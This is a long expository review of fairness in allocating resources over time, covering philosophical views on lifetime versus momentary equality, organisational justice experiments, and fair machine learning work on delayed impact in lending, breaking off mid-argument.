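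If the charity makes up whatever a household lacks, the household has less reason to provide for itself. Economists call this moral hazard, and Aktipis and colleagues recognise it as a way to cheat in need-based sharing. Maasai partners expect each other to manage their herds responsibly, and people can choose their partners carefully. But the simulations don't test whether these safeguards are enough, because the herders in them can't choose how much care to take.

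Scarcity limits the problem. Suppose B works less and its shortfall rises from 4 to 5 kg, while A and C are still short of 2 and 6 kg. Under largest shortfall first, B gets 2.5 kg instead of 2, so the charity replaces half of the lost kilogram. Under equal fractions, it replaces about 0.3 kg. Only a charity with enough rice for everyone would replace all of it. But B's extra rice comes from other households. Under largest shortfall first, C gets half a kilogram less because B worked less.

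An allocator could also consider the cause of a shortfall. Campennì and colleagues describe ranchers in the American Southwest who expect repayment for help with routine work, such as rounding up cattle, but not for help after an injury, illness or death. The charity could likewise lend food when a household could have planned for the shortage and give it when the household couldn't. But some predictable needs are unavoidable. Someone with a chronic illness may know how much help they will need next year and still be unable to repay it.

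## Over what stretch of time is equality owed?

In the 12-day example, allocating parcels by need gives household A twice as many as household B. Whether B has a complaint depends on the period over which the charity owes the two households equality, which could be a day, the 12 days or a lifetime. Philosophers have argued about which period matters since the late 1980s, mostly with whole societies in mind.

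### Equality between complete lives

The standard answer is a lifetime. McKerlie's *Justice and the Elderly* quotes Thomas Nagel's 1991 statement that egalitarian principles concern "the prospective quality of their lives as a whole, from birth to death". On this complete-lives view, two people are equal if their lives contain the same total of whatever matters, such as welfare or resources, even if one had most of it early and the other late.

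One reason to assess equality over whole lives is that a person's good year can make up for their own hard year, but not for someone else's. Another is that a person may have less because of their own earlier choices. Davies, in *Health(care) and the temporal subject*, gives the example of Chris, who spends his money at the cinema every night, and Jenny, who saves hers. At the end of the month Chris has less, but someone who looked only at that day could not tell that this was his own doing.

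The view also explains why many people object less to rules based on age than to rules based on race or sex. McKerlie notes that a compulsory retirement age, or an age limit for kidney dialysis, need not make complete lives unequal if it stays in force, because everyone who lives long enough faces the same limit.

### Lives that change places

McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, objected that complete lives can be equal while people are very unequal at every moment. In one example, two castes take turns dominating each other for long periods of equal length. In a later example, now known as Unequal City, old people live in miserable, overcrowded retirement homes while young people live in comfort. The old had the same comforts when they were young, and the young will end up in the same homes.

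Temkin imagines two equally deserving servants of God. One has 40 years of every blessing while the other has 40 years of misery, and then they swap. Temkin doubts that the coming swap would adequately answer the servant who is suffering now.

If these societies are unequal in a way that matters, egalitarians must compare something shorter than a life. McKerlie and Temkin distinguish two ways to do so:

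- **Simultaneous segments:** compare how people fare during the same period, such as the present decade.
- **Corresponding segments:** compare how people fare at the same stage of life, such as one person's old age with another's.

The two comparisons differ only when one person is older than the other. Suppose each life has two periods, youth and old age, and A is a generation older than B, so that A is old while B is young. The numbers are levels of welfare.

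| A (youth, old age) | B (youth, old age) | Complete lives equal? | Simultaneous segments equal? | Corresponding segments equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 3, 1 | 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3 | 3, 3 | no | yes | no |
| 3, 1 | 2, 2 | yes | no | no |

The first row is a small version of Unequal City. Anyone who compares only corresponding segments of people's lives has no objection to it, because everyone has the same youth and the same old age.

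Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, accept that result. They argue that the egalitarian ideal is for everyone's life to follow the same pattern, which also makes complete lives equal. If that pattern includes a wretched old age, they think the objection is to bad planning or to people having too little to live on, rather than to inequality.

They reject simultaneous equality as an ideal because it ignores people whose lives don't overlap. In their example, everyone alive has the same high and rising welfare until a nuclear plant explodes, after which everyone has nothing. People are equal at every moment, but those born early have excellent lives and those born after the explosion have terrible ones.

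Temkin doesn't choose a single view, because each seems right in some cases and wrong in others. The choice affects policy. For example, many old people today are worse off than many young people. If equality matters between simultaneous segments of lives, that is a reason for transfers from young to old. But it is much less clear that these old people have had worse lives overall, or that they are worse off than today's young people will be at the same age.

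### Can two opposite inequalities cancel out?

Anyone who compares simultaneous segments must also decide how to combine the results from different periods. Galanis and Veneziani illustrate the difficulty with lives of four periods. In one society, half the people have welfare levels of 10, 10, 0 and 0, and the other half have 0, 0, 10 and 10. In another, half have 10 throughout and half have 0 throughout. Both societies have a gap of 10 in every period, so adding the gaps gives each a total of 40. Yet permanent inequality seems far worse than taking turns. If opposite gaps cancel instead, the first society has no inequality, which is the result McKerlie wanted to avoid.

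Huemer's *Non-Egalitarianism* uses a similar puzzle to argue against valuing equality at all. One premise is that how evenly benefits fall within a single life makes no difference in itself. If everyone in these societies had 5 in every period, each person would have the same total as when they take turns, so constant equality would be no better than taking turns. In any single period, taking turns looks just like permanent inequality, so if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its periods, taking turns is no better than permanent inequality. Constant equality is therefore no better than permanent inequality.

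An egalitarian can reject the assumption that the overall value is the sum of the periods' values. How bad it is for someone to have nothing this year may depend on what that person had in other years. But then nobody can judge a period without looking outside it, as defenders of the complete-lives view argue.

The length of the segments is also a problem. For the charity, we can add up the gap between the households' parcels within each segment of the 12 days.

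| Length of segment | Alternate | Six days each | All 12 to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 days | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 days | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 days | 0 | 0 | 12 |

With one-day segments, alternating daily between A and B is as unequal as giving A everything. With 12-day segments, giving each of them a six-day block is as equal as alternating. Bidadanure (2016), in *Making sense of age-group justice*, objects that McKerlie gives no reason to prefer one segment length to another. Someone who is worse off in every 20-year segment may be better off in half of the 10-year segments.

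Davies replies that a single moment is not an arbitrary choice, because it contains no shorter periods in which people could be unequal. But strict equality at every moment would be absurdly demanding. If two patients each needed a painful operation, the hospital would have to operate on both at the same time, so that neither was ever in more pain than the other.

A resource's purpose may give an allocator a better guide to the period over which shares should even out than a philosopher has when comparing whole lives. The case for letting a later surplus make up for an earlier shortfall weakens as later benefits become poorer substitutes for earlier ones. Shares of computing time for jobs with no deadline could therefore even out over months, but shares of food could not.

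### Is the wrong inequality, or being badly off?

Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, argues that the examples of changing places don't show that inequality at a time is bad, and that they better support the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, the trouble with Unequal City is that the old people are miserable, and the comfort of the young matters only because it shows that the city could do better.

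We can separate the two explanations by imagining that the young are made as miserable as the old. This would remove the inequality at each moment without helping anyone. Someone who cares about equality at a time must say that the city has improved in one respect, whereas a supporter of priority can say that it has only got worse. Temkin accepts the first conclusion but denies that it is damaging, because equality is one value among several and a change can increase equality while making things much worse overall.

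Kappel also recognises that someone could value both equality between complete lives and the relief of suffering. The main objection is that the priority view might explain the same judgements with a single principle. That simplicity is a weak reason to prefer the priority view here, because giving priority to people who are badly off at a given time doesn't explain why it matters that one person has had a much worse life than another when both are now equally well off.

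McKerlie, too, finds the priority view especially suitable for old people who are badly off now. The view doesn't always require helping the worst-off person, because the size of the benefit also counts. If a unit of benefit to the hungrier household counts double, the charity should still give the parcel to the other household when it would do three times as much good there. Always serving the largest shortfall gives more weight to the worst off than most versions of the priority view would.

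Davies prefers a threshold, so that people's claims become much stronger when their health at a given moment falls below an adequate level. The argument for looking at moments is based on an example of two people who both live to 80. Adali has very poor health until 40, at 0.2 quality-adjusted life years per year, and good health afterwards, at 0.8. Bilal has perfect health until 40, at 1 per year, and terrible health afterwards, at 0.1. Adali's total is 40 quality-adjusted life years and Bilal's is 44.

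Suppose doctors can offer further treatment to only one of Adali and Bilal when both are 40. Every principle that compares only complete lives favours Adali, who has less in total. Yet Bilal faces 40 years of terrible health, while Adali will be fairly well. Davies argues only that this gives Bilal some claim to priority, which other reasons could outweigh. That claim is hard to reject, and it is enough to show that lifetime totals are not all that matters.

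The case for a threshold, rather than priority at every level, is that many health needs can be fully met. Once a patient's pain is gone, they have no further claim to pain relief, even if other people are much healthier. Davies suggests that one such threshold is the point where a condition becomes intolerable. People below it should get help even if they are partly to blame, as with a motorcyclist who crashed without a helmet, while people above it can bear the consequences of their own choices.

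In *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, Gosseries (2023) also supports a basic minimum at every point in life, but warns against guaranteeing much more than that. Some people plan to earn most of their money early, like professional footballers, and others plan to wait decades for a return, like people who plant slow-growing trees. The more money people must contribute to keep everyone's income steady, the less free they are to follow their own plans.

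Others defend the complete-lives view by asking what a prudent person would choose. Norman Daniels proposes that a fair division between age groups is the one people would choose for their own lives if they did not know their age. On this view, nobody would choose Unequal City if a more even life were better overall. But McKerlie points out that help in extreme old age is expensive, often achieves little, and comes at an age many people never reach, so a prudent planner might spend very little on it. Davies concludes that the proposal can rule out severe hardship in old age only by adding a minimum at each time, which is the principle the proposal was meant to replace.

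### Unequal relations

Bidadanure objects to how people relate to one another in these cases. The castes are wrong because one group has power over the other, and Unequal City is suspect because it separates old people from everyone else and is likely to treat them as inferior. In *Justice Across Ages*, a response to critics, Bidadanure (2023) accepts that benefits and burdens can even out over time but insists that domination and exclusion cannot, so 20 years as a master do not cancel 20 earlier years as a servant.

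Cass (2023), in *Relational and Distributive Equality*, replies that some goods must be available at every moment for reasons that don't depend on how people relate to one another. Suppose we could score how much control people have over their own lives. Someone who scores 2 in one half of life and 3 in the other has the same total as someone who scores 5 and then 0, but the second person has no control for half a lifetime. Cass would therefore object to a society that denied free speech only to old people, even if they had more influence than usual when young. Bidadanure agrees that this would be wrong but thinks the main egalitarian reason is that people without basic liberties cannot relate to others as equals.

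Cass also argues that some unequal relations can even out over time. If one flatmate does all the housework this year and the other does it next year, neither seems to have a complaint. Bidadanure answers that cleaning for someone doesn't make you their inferior, so the flatmates are sharing a burden rather than taking turns as the inferior. Taking turns controlling each other would still be unacceptable.

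Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, questions whether the wrong has anything to do with equality. Two people who can each shoot the other at any time are equally at each other's mercy. If that is bad, domination is bad even between equals. Bidadanure responds that domination, properly defined, requires a hierarchy, and that treating people as equals means respecting their dignity as well as treating them alike. The dispute is partly about what "domination" means, and both sides oppose the castes.

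Davies's more substantial objection is that leaving people in avoidable pain may well express disrespect, but it does so because pain is bad in itself. Relations therefore can't be the whole explanation. Still, Bidadanure's distinction is useful to an allocator. Under the six-day blocks, B might eat from its own stores until its turn comes. If B has to beg A for rice instead, A gains power over B, and B's six parcels at the end don't undo that.

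### Making up for the past

The views also differ on past inequality. Suppose household A happened to receive 10 more parcels than household B last month, the two are equally well off today, and the charity has 10 parcels to give. If equal totals matter and the households' lives have otherwise been equal, B should get all 10. If only the present matters, each should get five, whether the charity cares about equality, priority or sufficiency. Davies says explicitly that people have a claim to help while a shortfall lasts, but no claim to compensation afterwards.

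The views often agree, because past shortfalls often leave people worse off in the present. If B borrowed money for food last month and is still in debt, priority at a time also favours B. The views conflict only when the past loss no longer affects how well off B is. A discounted memory is a compromise between them, since it compensates for recent losses more than for old ones.

Compensation also suits some goods better than others. If a hospital gave pain relief first to whoever had suffered most over a lifetime, someone with mild pain could be treated before someone in agony. But if an eight-year-old and an 80-year-old will both die without treatment, it seems relevant that one has had ten times as many years as the other. Davies considers using lifetime totals to break ties between people whose present needs are equal, which would handle both cases. But the person with the weaker lifetime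 claim would then have no chance. A lottery weighted towards the person who has had less would give both some chance.

### From whole lives to one resource

Each moral view resembles one of the rules an allocator might follow, but supports it only under a further condition.

| What matters morally | Most similar rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Equality between complete lives | Cumulative equity | Recipients' lives are otherwise equal |
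| Equality between simultaneous segments | Per-step equality | Recipients are otherwise equally well off at that step |
| Equality between corresponding segments | The same treatment at the same stage, such as every household's first month | Recipients are otherwise equally well off at that stage |
| Priority or sufficiency at a time | Need-based rule | A shortfall in this resource shows who is badly off overall |

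These conditions matter because an allocator usually controls one resource for a limited time. Nagel's principle does not apply to "particular rewards to individuals at some time", which fairly describes 12 days of food parcels. If A has had a much easier life than B, a 6–6 split leaves their lives almost as unequal as before, and the complete-lives view would favour giving B more. Equal totals over 12 days are a form of equality between 12-day segments, so the charity still has to justify that length.

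Per-step equality has a similar problem. If A is hungry today and B is not, giving them equal chances of a food parcel does not narrow the expected gap between them. Someone who cares about equality now would give the parcel to A. Comparing simultaneous segments therefore supports per-step equality only when recipients start the day equally well off. Otherwise, it supports something closer to a need-based rule.

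The need-based rule fits its moral basis better, because the allocator can observe a present shortfall more easily than a lifetime total. But a charity that measures only hunger won't know when a household with enough food is about to lose its home.

Trying to take people's whole lives into account would create problems too. Gosseries notes that lifetime comparisons require information about the past and predictions about the future, so in practice they depend on rules of thumb. Davies adds that questioning patients about how badly their lives have gone could humiliate them, and suggests instead directing more of the overall health budget to conditions and areas that mainly affect people with worse lives. Governments can do that, but a single clinic or food charity usually can't.

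An allocator with such a narrow view can still have good reasons to give recipients equal totals. They may have paid equal shares into a common pool, or the allocator may have promised them equal treatment. It may also know nothing about how their lives differ, and so have no basis for favouring anyone. Because these reasons depend on the recipients' claims to this particular resource or on the allocator's ignorance, they hold whichever account of lifetime equality is correct.

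## How do people judge treatment that varies over time?

Recipients judge how fairly an allocator treats them, and their judgments affect whether they cooperate, complain or leave. Cumulative equity assumes that a later gain cancels an earlier loss of the same size. Recipients may not see it that way, whether or not the assumption is morally right.

Most of the evidence comes from organisational justice research, which studies fairness at work. Researchers distinguish between distributive justice (fair outcomes, such as pay), procedural justice (fair ways of deciding), interpersonal justice (respectful treatment) and informational justice (adequate explanations). They have usually measured these at a single moment. Fortin, Cojuharenco and colleagues (2016) went through more than a thousand empirical articles for *It's time for justice* and selected 194 that dealt with time in some way.

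*Current Directions in Organizational Justice* (Bobocel, 2021) describes evidence that employees' views of how fairly their managers treat them change from day to day, and that employees seem to be "keeping score" over both short and long periods. This evidence goes against an influential theory that people quickly form an overall impression of an authority and then interpret later events to fit it.

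### Low pay followed by high pay

In *The Effects of Stability and Presentation Order of Rewards on Justice Evaluations*, Park and Melamed (2016) tested whether overpayment makes up for underpayment. Each of 150 American undergraduates played a programmer in a small company, while a computer secretly played the manager and the other programmers. In each of 18 rounds, participants chose how much to invest, and under company guidelines the manager was supposed to return 1.3 times that amount. After every round, they rated the fairness of their reward on a 10-point scale.

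One group always received the promised return. In the other four groups, the manager underpaid for six rounds, overpaid for six and paid as promised for six. The deviations ranged from 10% to 30% and balanced out.

| Order of pay, six rounds each | Average fairness rating | Rounds left after underpayment ended |
|---|---|---|
| As promised throughout | 9.11 | – |
| As promised, high, low | 8.05 | 0 |
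| As promised, low, high | 7.07 | 6 |
| High, low, as promised | 6.71 | 6 |
| Low, high, as promised | 6.63 | 12 |

Participants rated steady pay about two points higher than varying pay on average. Underpayment lowered ratings more than overpayment raised them, and overpayment of 10% made no significant difference. This asymmetry alone would lower the average rating for varying pay, even if participants forgot each earlier round. But the four groups with varying pay had a similar mix of good and bad rounds, so without memory of earlier rounds, their average ratings would have been similar. They differed, which suggests that earlier rounds affected later ratings.

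Park and Melamed conclude that early rewards weigh more heavily than later ones. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that resentment about underpayment lasts, so early underpayment lowers more ratings because more rounds follow it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every rating concerned a single round rather than the whole sequence.

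Underpayment and overpayment also balanced only in percentage terms. Participants who invested less after the manager underpaid them would have gained less from later overpayment, so their actual losses and gains may not have cancelled out.

### Treatment that gets better or worse

Suppose one employee's rating of their treatment falls from 5 to 3 over a year, while a colleague's rises from 1 to 3. Hausknecht, Sturman and Roberson (2011), in *Justice as a Dynamic Construct*, use this example to explain justice trajectories, which combine the level of perceived fairness with its direction over time. They surveyed 523 working adults in January, April, July and October 2007. Most of the variation in fairness ratings came from lasting differences between people, but 25% to 38% came from changes in the same person's ratings over the year.

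Among people with the same final rating, those whose ratings had risen were more satisfied with their jobs, more committed to their employers and less inclined to leave. This held after the researchers adjusted for the attitudes each person had reported in January. An employee whose rating rose from 1 to 3 would probably have ended the year more content than one whose rating fell from 5 to 3, despite having a worse year overall.

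The pattern was the same when the researchers held each person's average rating for the year constant instead of the final one. This is closer to a test of cumulative equity because it compares people whose years were equally good overall but followed different trends. It suggests that equal totals can leave recipients with quite different attitudes.

In Park and Melamed's experiment, low pay followed by high pay produced worse ratings than the reverse. This is compatible with Hausknecht and colleagues' finding because Park and Melamed averaged ratings given along the way, whereas Hausknecht and colleagues measured attitudes at the end, and both patterns can occur in the same person. Under the six-day blocks, B may feel worse treated for most of the period and still be the more satisfied of the two on day 12.

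The survey is weaker evidence about shares of a resource than about treatment in general. When the researchers tested all four kinds of justice together, only the trend in procedural justice predicted all three attitudes, and the trend in distributive justice predicted none. They also measured distributive justice by asking whether outcomes reflected what employees contributed, which is the wrong test for a food charity. Bobocel criticises the field for defining distributive justice this narrowly and neglecting equality and need.

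The researchers invited 3,286 people but excluded anyone who changed jobs during the year, so they may have missed some of those who reacted most strongly to unfair treatment. All the answers were self-reported, and people who grow happier at work for some other reason may start to see their employer as fairer.

Whether treatment has improved or worsened over several years may also affect how people respond to it. Bobocel describes a four-year study by Rubenstein and colleagues in which current fair treatment had a stronger positive effect on employees' behaviour if their treatment had been improving. An allocator that has just corrected a long imbalance might therefore get a better response than one that treats people just as well now but used to treat them better.

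### Treatment that people cannot predict

Treatment can also go up and down without getting better or worse overall. Researchers call this justice variability and measure it over short periods, usually as the standard deviation of a person's daily fairness ratings.

In *Is Consistently Unfair Better Than Sporadically Fair?*, Matta, Scott and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 202 students to one of three kinds of treatment while they estimated share prices. After every 15 estimates, each student received a message that supposedly came from a supervisor in another room. One group always got respectful messages, such as "It's great to work with a motivated person." Another always got insults, and a third got respectful messages and insults in alternation. The students measured their own heart rates after each of the 12 messages.

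| Messages | Fairness rating at the end (1–5) | Average heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Always fair | 3.85 | 72.3 |
| Always unfair | 1.83 | 72.4 |
| Alternating | 2.43 | 77.2 |

Students who got alternating messages thought the supervisor was fairer than those who got only insults, but their heart rates were about five beats per minute higher, a modest difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. These figures leave out 36 students who had guessed that the supervisor was fictitious or admitted that they had not tried. With those students included, the pattern was the same but no longer met the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

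Students gave the fairness ratings after the whole sequence, so the ratings provide some of the evidence that Park and Melamed's experiment lacks. If fair and unfair messages had counted equally, we would expect the alternating group's rating to be about 2.84, halfway between the other two. The actual rating was 2.43, which suggests that a respectful message did not fully make up for an insult. But people may react differently to uneven shares, such as a missed parcel, than to uneven respect.

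The same researchers then surveyed 97 employees at the end of each working day for three weeks, collecting 995 responses. Employees whose supervisors' fairness varied more reported more stress, after adjusting for average fairness. Each additional point of standard deviation in fairness was associated with 0.44 points more stress on a five-point scale. Employees usually differed by much less than a full point on this measure, so a typical difference in variability was associated with a difference of about 0.12 points in stress, compared with about 0.19 points for a typical difference in average fairness.

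Steady treatment therefore seems to matter, but the field study doesn't show that it matters more than good treatment. Average fairness was 4.33 out of 5, which means few of these employees could have had consistently unfair supervisors. The claim that consistent unfairness is less stressful than mixed treatment rests mainly on the laboratory experiment.

Variability can also reduce the benefits of treating people well. In *Exchanging One Uncertainty for Another*, Matta, Scott and colleagues (2020) ran two diary studies, each lasting a week, one with 111 employees and the other with 362 in 104 workgroups. Where supervisors' respect was steady, an extra point of average respect was associated with a 0.66-point increase in pride in the group in the first study and a 0.51-point increase in the second. Where it fluctuated, the increases were 0.24 and 0.19, neither statistically significant.

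The explanation in both papers is that people use past fairness to predict how an authority will treat them, and erratic treatment leaves them uncertain by making that impossible. In a separate check, 99 people imagined receiving the laboratory messages. Those in the alternating group rated their uncertainty about fair treatment at 3.86 out of 5, compared with about 1.5 in the other two groups.

If uncertainty causes the stress, the charity should worry more about tossing a coin every day than about alternating. Under both policies a household gets a parcel on some days and nothing on others, but a household on a published rota knows which days those will be. The messages in the experiment alternated perfectly, but nobody told the students so, and the experiment doesn't show whether an announced pattern would have been less stressful.

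### When a machine does the allocating

Most of this research concerns human managers, or computers posing as them. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) had 40 people play a two-minute shooting game against a robot, while a second robot helped the players. In one game, the second robot divided its help equally. In two others, it helped only one player for a minute and both equally for the other minute.

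Participants rated the robot's fairness towards them at 3.48 out of 5 when it helped equally throughout. The ratings were 1.60 when the favouritism came in the first minute and 1.63 when it came in the second, so the order made almost no difference. When the favouritism came first, ratings rose from 1.92 halfway through to 2.22 at the end, but the rise was not significant.

But after favouring one player for a minute, the robot began to help both equally without making up for the other player's disadvantage. The study suggests that people do not quickly forgive an allocator that merely stops being unfair, but it doesn't test whether they would forgive one that compensated them.

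A small recent experiment involved an algorithm that balances totals over several rounds. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a robot in a simulated bakery assigned types of cookie to two workers for eight rounds. One worker was the participant, and the other was a program that the participant believed was human. One version of the robot maximised output. Another tried to match tasks to the two workers' abilities and preferences equally well over the whole session.

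After testing the second version on six people, the researchers concluded that its formula might not match what team members consider fair. This may be because the formula lets an advantage in one respect cancel a disadvantage in another. For example, it can give a perfect score when one worker gets tasks they are good at but dislike and the other gets tasks they like but are bad at. The researchers then designed a version that balanced output with a different fairness measure, and report that people found it fairer than the robot that only maximised output. This is weak evidence, because the test had seven participants and all of them worked with the output-maximising robot first.

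People may also be less exacting than the formal standards. In the first experiment in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), participants received a full proportional share, a larger share, a much smaller one, or one that met only PROP1 or the maximin share, and said whether they found it acceptable. They accepted the smallest share significantly less often than the others, among which acceptance did not differ significantly. This gives some reason to think that households would tolerate a small running gap, although the experiment tested how much people received rather than when, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people see those allocations as equally fair.

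### Using recipients' reactions

An allocator should not simply try to maximise recipients' fairness ratings. Park and Melamed's participants rated large overpayments as fairer than the promised amount, so their ratings partly reflected how much they got. Bobocel cites research showing that employees consider charismatic supervisors fairer even when those supervisors follow the rules of fair treatment no better than others do. Trusting people also rate the same treatment as fairer than less trusting people do.

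Stress is no better as a measure of fairness, because students had almost the same average heart rate whether their supervisor always praised them or always insulted them. Judged by stress, a charity that never gave household B anything might score as well as one that fed it every day.

Reactions are more useful for choosing between policies that already meet the commitment. For example, they are a reason to prefer alternation to the six-day blocks, because B's long wait under the blocks comes at the start, when resentment would have the most time to build and last. If the charity can divide its parcels, giving each household half every day avoids both the wait and the variation.

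Correcting a mistake is harder. Suppose the charity wrongly denies B three parcels. Three replacements would restore equal totals, but B may still feel unfairly treated. A fourth might help, but it would put A behind and give A reason to complain. The charity could instead deliver the three missing parcels promptly, explain what went wrong and show how it has changed its procedure. Hausknecht and colleagues' results give some support to the last step, since improvements in procedural justice were the most consistent predictor of better attitudes.

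## What if an allocation changes its recipients' later condition?

Some allocations affect recipients long afterwards. A loan can pay for training that raises someone's income, or it can become a debt they cannot repay. Researchers call this later change the allocation's delayed impact. An allocator that treats two groups equally in every decision can therefore leave one of them worse off than if it had ignored fairness.

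In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) introduced a simple model of the problem. A bank lends to two groups, A and B, and A's members have lower credit scores on average. The bank sets a score threshold for each group and lends to everyone above it. People with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repaying raises a borrower's score by a fixed amount, and defaulting lowers it by a fixed amount.

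Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in their score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. If a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns, its expected return, measured in repayments, is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is positive only when p is above 4/5. Borrowers with a chance between 2/3 and 4/5 would therefore gain on average from loans that lose the bank money.

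Liu and colleagues calculate the change in a group's average score. For each score, they multiply the share of the group with that score by the fraction of those people who get loans and by the borrowers' expected change in score, then add up the results. They assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. The group improves if the sum is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative.

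### How an equal-rate rule can harm the group it favours

A bank that cares only about profit lends to people whose chance of repaying is above 4/5. Such loans raise scores on average, so this policy can't lower either group's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit than the borrower needs to benefit on average. But under this policy the bank may lend to very few members of group A.

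Two common fairness rules would make the bank lend to more of them. Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, require the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Under either rule, the bank still chooses the most profitable thresholds that the rule allows.

Suppose A makes up 20% of the population and the groups look like this:

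| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Expected score change | Bank's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 60% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 0% | −82.5 | −2.5 |

In every policy below, the bank lends to 60% of B.

| Policy | Share of A that gets loans | Change in A's average score | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
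| Highest profit | 10% | +5.25 | 0% |
| Equal selection rates | 60% | −4.5 | 44% |
| Equal opportunity | 53% | −2.0 | 36% |
| Best for A's average score | 30% | +6.75 | 8% |

Equal selection rates harm A because the bank doesn't want to give up its good customers in B. If the bank raises the common rate from 30% to 60%, it loses 1.5 units on each extra loan to A and earns 0.5 on each extra loan to B. Since B is four times as large, the bank gains 2 units for every 1.5 it loses. It therefore lends to people in A who have only an even chance of repaying, and their defaults lower A's average.

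The result depends on the size of the groups. If A made up 30% of the population, the extra loans to B would no longer cover the losses, and the bank would stop at a common rate of 30%. The same rule would then produce the best possible result for A's average score.

As lending to group A increases from zero, the group's average gain peaks when lending reaches 30% and falls to zero at 48%. Between 34% and 48%, the group still improves, but less than it would if the bank only maximised profit. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm, and they call an actual decline active harm.

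Equal opportunity does less damage than equal selection rates in this example, but it isn't always the safer rule. Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity helps the disadvantaged group and equal selection rates harm it, and cases where the reverse is true. If that group is very unequal internally, equal opportunity can make the bank lend to fewer of its members than it would if it simply maximised profit.

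They also applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white non-Hispanic borrowers. With the figures used above, equal selection rates lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity changed it by about as much as maximising profit did, and neither lowered it. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repayment earned, none of the policies lowered it, because the bank was far more cautious about lending to anyone.

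The data showed how often people with each score repaid, but Liu and colleagues chose the 75-point gain and 150-point loss themselves. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the harm is possible with realistic groups, but much weaker evidence about what an equal-rate rule would do to real borrowers. A fairness rule is more likely to help if a bank underestimates how often A's members repay, because the bank then lends them too little to begin with.

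Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead maximize the improvement in A's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, that means lending to 30% of A. To do this, the bank must predict accurately how loans affect people, which the equal-rate rule does not require.

### What happens over many rounds

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending. D'Amour and colleagues later simulated many rounds, using software that Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. They found that enforcing equal opportunity in every round did not produce it over the whole simulation.

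For example, suppose that in year 1 a bank lends to half of the applicants who would repay, and in year 2 it lends to 90% of such applicants, with the same rates in groups A and B. Group A has 100 applicants who would repay in year 1 and 300 in year 2, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over the two years, the bank lends to 320 of the 400 in A, or 80%, but only 240 of the 400 in B, or 60%. Equal rates in every round can therefore produce unequal overall rates when the number of eligible people changes, whereas equal shares in every round add up to equal totals.

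An allocator can also set separate requirements for the long run and for each round. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) measure how much a person's group affects a decision at a chosen future date through earlier decisions and their consequences. They limit that effect and, separately, any direct effect of group membership in each round. A long-run limit alone permits biased decisions along the way, and a limit in each round does not correct past discrimination. Hu and Zhang warn that the two aims can conflict.

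These methods need some knowledge of how people respond to decisions. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) instead has the allocator learn those responses as it makes decisions. It measures a disparity between 0 and 1 at each step, such as the gap between groups' acceptance rates, and limits the sum over a fixed horizon. The allocator can therefore exceed the average disparity allowed per step early on if it does sufficiently better later. Favouring one group now and another later does not cancel out, because disparity is never negative.

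With high probability, the algorithm's total excess losses and excess disparity grow no faster than about the square root of the number of practice periods, so the average excess per period shrinks towards zero. The proof of this bound assumes that the allocator can observe the state of the whole population and that this state changes according to a linear formula in known features.

In simulations based partly on census data, Yin and colleagues compared their learners with short-sighted policies that were also penalized for unequal acceptance rates. The short-sighted policies made the groups' qualification rates diverge, while the learners raised both groups to high rates. In another simulation, where accepting many people early made fewer of them qualified later, the learner gave up some immediate benefit to avoid this. But the simulated people changed according to a formula from evolutionary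 game theory, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real people could truly validate the approach. They add that losses or unfairness along the way may be difficult to justify to those affected.

A fairer policy can also benefit the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask which policies that look like reasonable compromises between profit and fairness before use still do after they have changed the population. If a borrower on whom the bank just breaks even repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is profitable. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. The bank therefore gains over two rounds by lending to borrowers slightly below its one-round threshold.

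Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, giving fairness too little weight leaves the bank worse off and the disadvantaged group no better off. The proof applies to a kind of fairness that never lowers any group's acceptance rate. If fairness means equal acceptance rates, the bank may also refuse good customers in B, so the result holds only if its gains from A outweigh that loss. They find the same pattern in credit-score data, again with assumed score changes.

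They also warn that if the bank's success is measured by how accurately it predicts repayment, its score can improve because borrowers are becoming less likely to repay. Someone who will almost certainly default is easy to classify correctly.

### The price of fairness and the case for investing

The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable profit that the bank loses by obeying a rule. The last column of the second table above shows this price in one case. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies the highest price possible in any case, under a rule that requires the groups' average scores to be within a set distance of each other after the bank's decisions.

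Over a single round, the share of profit lost to the fairness limit can provably approach 1 as the permitted distance between the groups' average scores approaches zero. Suppose everyone in group B is certain to repay, the bank breaks even on everyone in group A, and the groups' average scores start almost equal. All the profit comes from B, but every loan to B also raises B's average score.

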